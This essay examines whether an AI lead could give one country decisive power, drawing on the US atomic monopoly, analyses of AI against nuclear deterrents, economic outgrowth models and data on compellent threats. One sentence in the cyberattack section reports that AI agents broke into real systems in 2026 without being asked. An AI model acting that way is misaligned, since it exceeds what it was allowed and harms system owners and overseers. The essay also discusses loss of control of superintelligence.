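On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small laboratory effort into a crash programme. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people or fewer had been working on it early that year, and in May its leaders had asked for only 400 more. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, including miners and construction workers. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it because that was the quickest way to a working weapon. Holloway thinks they could have succeeded without espionage, though one or two years later. He notes in *Nuclear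 Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet test of August 29, 1949 came twenty months after the government's target date.

Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, so American restraint after 1945 might not have stopped him. But the bombing of Hiroshima sped up the Soviet programme more than years of intelligence reports had. Soviet spies had been reporting on Western atomic research since 1941, and Stalin made the bomb his first priority only after Hiroshima.

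Stalin's public indifference was part of the same policy. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He had already followed this policy at the foreign ministers' meeting in London, which opened five weeks after Hiroshima. The Americans and the British refused to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until their pro-Soviet governments became more democratic. In cables published in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* (Pechatnov, 1999), Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to make no concessions on Romania and not to fear a meeting that ended without decisions. Molotov asked Byrnes during the meeting whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The meeting broke up in early October, and Byrnes went home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

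Byrnes then made the first move by proposing another meeting, in Moscow in December. There the Soviets agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They also accepted small changes to the governments of Bulgaria and Romania, which cleared the way for Western recognition of both. Stalin had drawn his lesson a few days earlier, writing that with partners like the United States and Britain "we cannot achieve anything serious if we begin to give in to ...".

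The cables from London that Pechatnov quotes are about Romania, Japan and procedure, so the claim that the bomb made Stalin tougher is an inference. He wanted to control Romania anyway, and his army was already there. But the cables are strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction that the bomb would make Stalin more flexible. The bomb also did not stop Moscow from consolidating its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists rigged Poland's election in January 1947, and by the spring of 1948 they had also taken power in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

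### Iran and Berlin

Truman later claimed one clear success, in Iran. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and were due to leave by March 2, 1946, but stayed until May. At a 1952 press conference, Truman said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum and that the troops "got out" (Truman Library, 1952). The story grew as others repeated it. In TIME's *Good Old Days*, Senator Henry Jackson recalls Truman telling him that he had given the Soviet ambassador 48 hours before he would drop the bomb, and that the troops had moved in 24.

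Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, concluded that the ultimatum was a myth Truman had created. The State Department could find no record of it, and George Kennan, who was then at the American embassy in Moscow, did not remember one. A historian who counted atomic threats from memoirs would therefore have included a successful threat that was never made.

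The Americans protested and supported Iran's complaint at the United Nations. But Stalin also left with a promise of Iranian oil, and the State Department's Office of the Historian places the withdrawal after an agreement between Iran and the Soviet Union. In a letter of May 8, Stalin (1946) told Jafar Pishevari, the leader of the Soviet-backed government in Iranian Azerbaijan, that Iran was not in a revolutionary crisis and that Soviet troops there gave the British and Americans an excuse to keep theirs in other countries. He did not mention the bomb, though he would hardly have told a disappointed ally that he feared it. By the end of the year Iranian troops had retaken Azerbaijan, and in 1947 Iran's parliament rejected the oil deal, so Stalin lost in Iran. The bomb may have been one reason for his caution, but nobody has found evidence that it was the main one.

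In June 1948 Stalin tested the West in Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. He blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, home to more than two million people. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Europe as a signal. They were not modified to carry atomic bombs, and it is unclear whether Stalin knew this. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. Stalin did not shoot down their aircraft, and in May 1949 he lifted the blockade.

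The monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the Berlin blockade, and the airlift did more than the bombers to end it. But Stalin stopped short of war in a place where his army was far stronger, and fear of the bomb is a plausible reason. Holloway does not think Stalin wanted a war. In his view, Stalin raised the tension to show that nobody could push him around, even though this helped bring about NATO, the Western alliance founded in April 1949.

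### The Baruch Plan

The monopoly also failed to produce an agreement on controlling the weapon. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, endorsed a plan written largely by its scientific consultants. An international authority would own or run the dangerous parts of atomic production, such as uranium mines and the plants that make material for bombs, so that no country could secretly build a weapon. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on June 14. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was that violators would face certain punishment, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

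Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would ban the bomb first and then discuss how to verify compliance. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open their country and stop their programme while the Americans still had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking on the Soviets. Neither government seriously considered changing its position. On December 31 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council.

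Soviet documents suggest that Stalin was never going to accept the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how he approved a proposal for inspections in November 1946, after one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that its position looked weak. This made the Soviet alternative more presentable, but the crash programme to build a Soviet bomb continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that telling Stalin about the bomb early would lead to cooperation, but he gave up that view. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb before using it, because that might have done less damage to relations.

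Nobody tried Stimson's direct approach. Holloway found no substantive discussion of the bomb between Washington and Moscow from Hiroshima until the United Nations talks began ten months later. The record therefore cannot show that every offer would have failed. But the American lead did give Stalin a reason to refuse the offer he received, since accepting it might have kept the Soviet Union permanently behind.

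### Why nobody attacked the Soviet programme

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons, and air force general Orvil Anderson, who argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy you. By that definition, destroying the force first would be self-defence. In 1947 a board that evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific proposed that the country prepare to strike before an enemy could do serious damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, agreed that the president should consider it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control.

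None of this became policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Many Americans also thought it wrong to strike first. In 1950 Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College after recommending preventive war in an interview. That year the government also disowned a speech by the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, about starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

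Military planners were also cautious because they did not believe the bomb would win a war. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs on a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but thought it might unite the Soviet people and strengthen their will to fight. In 1941 the Soviet Union had lost the regions that produced more than half its coal and steel, and had kept fighting. The war plan approved in December 1949 assumed that Soviet armies would overrun most of western Europe, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa.

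The choice comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose that a war now would cost N, and that a war later, after the rival has the bomb, would cost M and has probability p. Ignoring any chance that an attack now fails to prevent the later war, attacking now limits the damage only if

p × M > N.

If a later war with the Soviet Union would be five times as destructive as attacking first, the probability of that war must be above 20% for an attack to reduce expected destruction. Advocates of attacking tended to treat the later war as close to certain, and on that assumption an attack would reduce expected destruction even if the later war were only slightly worse. No such war has happened, so its probability may have been low, although nobody would be alive to look back on a war that was destructive enough.

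In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials took the idea of forcing a showdown before their advantage ran out more seriously than people later remembered. They worried most about losing it after the Soviet test had ended the monopoly. By then they also thought the United States was too weak on the ground to risk a showdown, so they decided to rearm first. During the monopoly itself, anyone who trusted the CIA's estimate thought several years were left, so the advantage hardly seemed to be running out.

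### What the monopoly may have achieved

The best argument for the monopoly is that it kept the Soviet army out of western Europe. Winston Churchill claimed in March 1949 that without the American bomb, Europe would have become communist and London would have come under bombardment. Holloway offers some support, writing that the bomb made Stalin more cautious as well as more stubborn, and gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend western Europe. But he also finds that Stalin thought the next big war was 20 or 30 years away, and the exhausted Soviet Union had good reasons to avoid one. It is hard to show that the bomb deterred an attack the Soviets may never have planned.

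Korea is a rough test of whether the monopoly restrained Stalin. If it alone had held him back, he should have taken more risks once it ended. On September 24, 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test, his government told North Korea not to invade the South. On January 30, 1950, Stalin changed his mind. Holloway attributes this more to the communist victory in China than to the Soviet bomb, since the Soviets had barely enough plutonium for three bombs at the end of 1949. But the bomb did have some effect. When Chinese leaders debated entering the war in autumn 1950, those in favour argued that their Soviet ally's bomb would deter the Americans from using theirs.

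The American monopoly supports the "do not lose" version of the argument for racing fairly well, since the United States did not have to fear anyone else's monopoly and western Europe stayed free. It supports the "win" version much less, because the Americans got little from Moscow that they could trace to the bomb.

Critics of racing such as Graylin cite the four-year monopoly as a reason to doubt that AI could bring a permanent advantage. An advocate of racing can answer that the American lead was short and that the United States built bombs slowly during it. It had 13 bombs after two years and 170 after four, but more than 1,100 by 1953, when the CIA had expected the first Soviet test. If the monopoly had lasted until then, Stalin would have faced a much greater threat. Some of that growth was a response to the Soviet test and the Korean War, so a longer monopoly might have come with a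 smaller arsenal. Still, the monopoly years are weak evidence about an advantage that could grow a hundredfold in months, as some people expect of AI.

Atomic weapons and advanced AI also differ in what they can do. In practice, Truman could have stopped the Soviet programme only by killing enormous numbers of people and probably losing western Europe for years. If a government's AI could disable a rival's laboratories without killing anyone, attacking early would do much less harm, and the case for it would be much harder to resist.

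## Whether advanced AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent

The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), fear of nuclear retaliation then helped keep the superpowers from total war. China and Russia can both retaliate against a nuclear attack now. A lead in AI might win the United States battles, customers and allies without changing that. To have a decisive strategic advantage over either country, the United States would also have to take away that country's ability to retaliate.

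### What disarming a nuclear power requires

A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack, protects even a weak state because, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained, a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon extends this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

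States protect these forces by hiding, moving or burying them. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do: keep the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, shoot down whatever it still launches, and overcome the attacker's own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. The attacker has to do all of this at about the same time.

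Silos are the easiest target because everyone knows where they are. But their owner can launch on warning, firing the missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack. Missiles from Russia or China take up to 30 minutes to reach the United States. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from submarines on low, fast paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, leaving the defender much less time.

The attacker needs near-total success. If 100 warheads survive the first strike and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

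| Warheads left to stop | 95% chance of stopping each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost 0 | 5% | 74% |

An attacker that has already destroyed most of the arsenal has much better odds of stopping the remaining warheads, so the methods below are more dangerous in combination. But the attacker also has to know its success rate in advance. If it believes it has a 99% chance of stopping each warhead and the true figure is 95%, its chance of stopping all of 100 warheads is less than 1%.

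In practice, failures would not be independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. For the same average success rate, linked failures make a perfect result more likely, but they also make an imperfect one much worse.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they think AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface.

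The attacker would still have to build the sensors. Pimpale expects a leading country to launch a dense constellation of radar satellites, along with satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. Moving submarines leave a detectable wake only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather and reach down about 200 metres. Satellites would reveal a submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would then have to follow it. Current drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves, and the attacker would need an enormous number of them.

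The defender has cheaper options, such as jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its own submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could hunt them.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, though, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised, because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could not have destroyed them all at once. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick forecasts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would offer little reassurance if AI made it possible to do 20 years of research in two or three.

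Mobile launchers are a better target for AI. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a system to recognise them. Most unclassified studies assume the attacker finds the rough location of a launcher and then destroys the whole area with nuclear weapons.

The area where a mobile launcher could be depends on its speed and how long ago it was last seen. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour and was last seen 30 minutes ago could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. Doubling its speed makes the area four times as large. Cutting the delay to three minutes makes it 100 times smaller, so fast analysis would help the attacker a lot. But the delay includes the attacking missile's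 flight time. Even with perfect tracking, a 10-minute flight leaves an area of about 140 square kilometres, unless the missile can change course on the way.

Defenders can cover roads with netting, build decoys, hide launchers in tunnels and, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Most of these measures do not require advanced AI, so a country could fall behind in AI and still protect its launchers. AI may improve deception, though, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) includes deception among the uses of AI that the American armed forces should pursue.

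Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the software. Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. Some real cases of a problem may be manageable even if the problem is proven hard in general, so Geist's result is best taken as a reason to doubt that AI could enable such a strike.

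### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could also stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, without attacking the weapons themselves. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* raises the possibility of a "splendid first cyber strike" by an AI extremely good at finding weaknesses in enemy networks. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and some of them certainly have flaws. The danger grows as countries replace old wired equipment with digital systems.

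Of these methods, a cyberattack on nuclear command and warning systems needs the least new hardware, and AI is already good at hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into several real systems in 2026 without anyone asking them to. But nuclear command networks are among the best defended in the world, and their owners keep much of the equipment disconnected from other networks. Pimpale thinks outright hacking is unlikely and expects AI to confuse or delay the enemy's warning systems instead. A delay of a few minutes could greatly help an attack that was also destroying launchers and submarines.

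A cyberattack alone would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, and the attacker would then have to destroy them or overthrow the enemy's government. The attacker might also need access to the enemy's network for months or years beforehand. If the enemy discovered the intrusion, they could interpret it as the start of a nuclear attack.

Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if its command authority was destroyed. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and might survive a direct nuclear hit.

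### Shooting down what is left

A national missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit every warhead. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. In *Situational Awareness* he points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles, and he imagines robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. At the same success rate, however, about three of 300 warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be 5%. Intercontinental missiles are also much faster than most of what Iran launched.

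Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence affordable by lowering the cost of interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the enemy's costs stayed the same, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. He therefore thinks a leading country could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It would need that many partly because most of them would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment.

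Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The accounts he cites, from the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest that this would be hard. Production takes between 31% and 51% of their spending, and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production would also have to become 70 to 80% cheaper. Pimpale argues that large further savings are possible because production includes a good deal of office work and many expensive components contain little material.

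Decoys could cancel the advantage. If each missile carried nine decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, stopping it would take ten interceptors, which at the new price would cost as much as the missile. A rival could also send warheads by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of kilometres, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. The rival's costs are also unlikely to stay the same. If Chinese laboratories are only six to nine months behind American ones, China's military engineers will soon have similar help from AI.

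### Drones and weapons nobody has invented

Aschenbrenner proposes using millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into a rival's territory, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them, which shows that smuggled drones can hit aircraft parked in the open. Mouse-sized drones would have trouble with other targets. They hold little energy and almost no explosive, so someone would have to carry them close to their targets, and they could not reach a submarine on patrol. They would also need to report what they found without anyone noticing the signals. Building a billion of them would take a new industry, and the discovery of a few could warn the target.

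Other weapons may come from science that does not exist yet, such as a way to deactivate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons from a distance. Nobody can check such a claim, and Fearon compares arguing about it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could control the minds of foreign leaders, he writes, nobody could trust their own government with it either. The sensible policy would then be to stop all such work everywhere, by force if necessary, and racing would make little sense.

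Fearon proposes that AI cannot break the laws of physics or foresee which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. He concedes that these limits leave a great deal possible. A physicist in 1900 who listed the weapons that known laws allowed would have left out the atomic bomb. A single invention would still have to work against submarines, trucks, bombers and buried silos, which are hard to attack for different reasons.

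### How certain a leader would have to be

A country cannot rehearse a disarming strike on an enemy's submarines or networks without risking war, and its simulations are only as good as its knowledge of systems the enemy works hard to hide. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers reported that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and then fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. Truman did not attack the Soviet Union even when the United States had a nuclear monopoly.

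Some strategists think an attacker does not need to destroy every enemy weapon. They favour damage limitation, a long-standing American policy of destroying as many as possible so that fewer can strike back. Losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and a government that expects to lose two might take more risks in a crisis. Many academics reply that no political goal is worth losing even two cities. Pimpale adds that accurate missiles with small warheads could disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral objection to attacking. His figure counts only deaths in the target country, not those from any retaliation.

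People in different professions often disagree about how certain to be. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a great deal of hype about deterrence, especially among technologists. Winter-Levy says that AI experts are not experts on nuclear weapons and that nuclear experts do not always follow the latest AI.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

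For about 80 years, each advance in finding or stopping nuclear weapons has led to a new way of protecting them. The sceptics expect the same to happen with AI. Their Foreign Affairs article, republished by the Bulgarian site Fakti as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), concludes that deterrence will probably survive but that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could change this.

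The best argument that AI is an exception concerns speed. If superintelligence accelerates military research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, a rival without it would still work at the old pace. Suppose an attacker needs five years to build a system for finding launchers, and the defender, starting at the same time, needs four to counter it. The defender is ready a year before the attacker. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one year, the defender's launchers are exposed for three years. If the defender gets the same AI six months after the attacker and can then respond in a year, they are exposed for only six months. The danger depends on the size of the lead as well as the speed of progress.

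Whether advanced AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent also depends on whether the rival can detect the threat as it develops. A rival that sees a country launch thousands of satellites or test interceptors can start building decoys, but it may not notice when software improves the country's analysis of intelligence it already collects. Improved analysis could therefore catch the rival unprepared, though it would be limited to what existing sensors can detect.

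Factories, budgets and armed forces slow the rest down. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to the country that reorganises its arms industry best, which depends more on politics than on intelligence. Robots could remove much of the delay if they took over the building work, as Aschenbrenner expects. History gives good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough. It is a much weaker guide to a lead of several years in a world where robots build factories, and nobody knows how likely that world is.

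### Outgrowing a nuclear power

A country might also gain dominance without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until its rivals can no longer challenge it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries grew much faster than the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how this could happen.

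If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI systems and robots can do all work, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output, and growth speeds up. In the simplest model, an economy of starting size Y₀ has, after time t, a size of

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. A larger economy then grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, so the first is 1.5 times as large. Halfway to the time when the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output, it is twice as large as the other, and nine tenths of the way there it is six times as large. Real growth would hit limits well before the end.

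But if the other countries trade with one another, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The biggest obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is copying. If American AI systems run German factories, the new machines will be in Germany. Companies would want to sell their services abroad, so the government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort, and considers a bloc of allies most likely to succeed.

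In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations of two competing economies. In some, copying and slow investment closed the gap. In others, a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without any intelligence explosion, because widespread use of AI produced data and profits that supported further use. The model assumes that AI systems are reliable and under control, so it cannot show whether cutting safety to gain a lead is worthwhile.

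Nuclear weapons can deter a much richer country. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and both countries resist American demands on matters they consider vital. But a nuclear-armed country that fell far behind economically could still lose its customers, its allies and any share in the resources of space, even if its territory remained safe. Threatening nuclear war over a rival's growth would be hard, since there might never be one moment that justified the risk.

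Growth could also pay for the military methods. A country with 20 times its rival's budget can spend $10 on defence for every $1 the rival spends on missiles, using at most half of its own budget. But the rival would have years of warning and could build more weapons in that time.

### Whether winning would be worth it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and name two things that would then have to be true. The leap in capability must be sudden, because rivals could keep up with or interfere with a gradual one, and it must defeat nuclear deterrents.

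They argue that racing is extremely dangerous if both conditions hold. A nuclear-armed rival that understood what was coming would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project. A very rapid leap would leave little time to make the system controllable, and losing control of a system stronger than every army would be a catastrophe for the winner too. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

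Spying makes the problem worse, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal the technology, and China has more reason to use force if it cannot. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not use force and find none of them convincing. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely at such a scale. China might also expect to win the race, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

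They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected value of 10p and racing has an expected value of 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth.

The numbers are only illustrative, and an advocate of racing would value winning much more highly. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing makes sense. Suppose the US government thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and that there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence if America does not. If it fears both outcomes equally, it will go ahead. Their argument is strongest against the "win" version of the case for racing, because it shows how much danger comes with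 the advantage. It is weaker against someone convinced that the rival will not stop.

A country that only wants to avoid losing could instead make its deterrent harder to defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. If decoys, hidden launchers and better command systems cost less than the means of overcoming them, a country can fall somewhat behind in AI and still have an effective deterrent. These measures also carry risks, because faster launchers have more accidents and officers with more authority to fire could start a war by mistake.

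## How often stronger states get their way by threats

A country with a lead in AI might hope to tell a nuclear rival what to do even if it can't disarm it. Advocates of the "win" version of the racing argument expect roughly this. They think other governments will do as America asks once they see how far ahead it is. That is a claim about compellence. Political scientists have counted how often compellent threats worked between 1918 and 2001, and the strongest states succeeded less often than most people would guess.

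### What counts as a threat

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), the main list of such threats, identifies 210 occasions on which one or more states demanded that another state change something and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states together, so the list contains 242 challenger-target pairs.

Sechser counts a threat only if it comes with an explicit demand for a material change, such as withdrawing troops or admitting weapons inspectors. The threat can be a statement or a troop movement, and it needs no deadline. He excludes threats between countries already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and demands that a target accept something the challenger has already done. He also excludes the 1996 dispute in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the same islet and telling each other to drop the claim, because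 either could have complied by doing nothing. He treats China's 1950 warning to the Americans not to enter North Korea as a deterrent threat and excludes it, because they had not yet entered. He includes bluffs, since a target often cannot tell at the time that a threat is a bluff.

Older datasets mix threats with other events. In one widely used collection of international crises, about 85% of the entries contain no coercive threat. Such collections also tend to count winning a war as winning the crisis. Sechser instead records the 1991 American ultimatum to Iraq as a failed threat, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive its troops out.

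Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%. This figure includes some cases in which the challenger also used force. Czechoslovakia, for example, reversed its political reforms in 1968 only after the Soviet Union invaded. Just over 30% of threats won full compliance without any force. Sechser cites two studies of threats meant to deter attacks on other countries, which found success rates of 59% and 50%. He treats the gap as tentative, because governments issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

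Strong states make most threats. Major powers were the challengers in 55% of the challenger-target pairs, and minor powers were the targets in 85%. Yet challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has good reason to expect success, so this does not prove that weakness helps. Signals sent during the dispute predict the outcome better. Half of the threats accompanied by a show of force worked, compared with one in eight of the others.

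### What nuclear weapons added

If superior weapons make other states obey, the effect should be clearest with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested this in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, using the same list of threats and the stricter measure of success.

| Comparison | Success rate with the nuclear advantage | Success rate without it |
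|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, after allowing for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| State in a territorial dispute has them (share winning concessions) | 35% | 36% |

The other factors include conventional strength, past conflict between the two countries, the stakes and whether the challenger made a show of force. The difference in the third row is not statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann also tried counting warheads, comparing arsenals by ratio and by difference, and treating partial compliance or limited fighting as success. None of these changes produced an advantage for nuclear states. Nuclear states made shows of force in 78% of their disputes, compared with 74% for other states, so they were not noticeably bolder.

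The figures on territory come from a separate study in the same book of 348 disputes between 1919 and 1995. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, adds that nuclear states used force in 23 confrontations over seven of these disputes and made no major territorial gain in 70% of those confrontations.

### How much the numbers can rule out

The result for nuclear states rests on few cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann list 10 successes and 41 failures, or 51 threats, although they give the total as 49 in a footnote. If the 51 threats were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 11% to 33%. Allies made several of the threats jointly, so the 51 are not all separate events. Counting each joint threat once leaves 8 successes in 42 threats and an interval of 10% to 33%.

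These intervals are narrow enough to exclude a large advantage. If nuclear states succeeded half the time, the chance of ten or fewer successes in 51 threats would be less than one in 100,000. But the top of the range is about the same as the 32% success rate for other states, so the figures are consistent with anything from a disadvantage to no difference. Kyle Beardsley, a reviewer in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), makes the general point that standard statistical tests are designed to detect a difference, and that failing to find one does not prove there is none.

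The average also combines countries with very different success rates. In the chapter's lists, the United States succeeded in 6 of 17 threats (35%), while the other nuclear states together succeeded in 4 of 34 (12%). South Africa and Israel made 11 threats, mostly demands that a neighbour stop helping guerrillas, and none worked. For an American reader, the useful finding is that the United States, with the world's most powerful weapons, succeeded about as often as non-nuclear states, not that a nuclear arsenal makes threats backfire.

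### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are a poor means of getting what challengers usually want. A nuclear attack cannot free hostages, and it would ruin any territory the attacker hoped to take. Where bombing would help, a great power can usually use conventional weapons instead. Using a nuclear weapon would also bring sanctions and isolation, and lead neighbours to rush to build their own bombs. And the challenger has usually lived for years without what it demands. In their example, Pakistan badly wants the Indian-held part of Kashmir but has survived for decades without it, so India has little reason to believe that Pakistan would destroy New Delhi to get it.

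The argument can be put as a formula. A threat is believable if the state that made it would rather carry it out than back down. Let V be the value of what it demands, p the chance that an attack would obtain it, K the cost of attacking and B the cost of backing down in public. The threat is believable if

pV + B > K.

With nuclear weapons, K is enormous and p is often close to zero.

Advanced AI could change both p and K. Robots and drones that can seize and hold ground would raise p, and a cyberattack that disables a port without killing anyone would lower K. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to what an AI lead could achieve against a country that cannot retaliate. Against a nuclear-armed country such as China, K stays high whatever weapon the challenger uses, because the target can retaliate.

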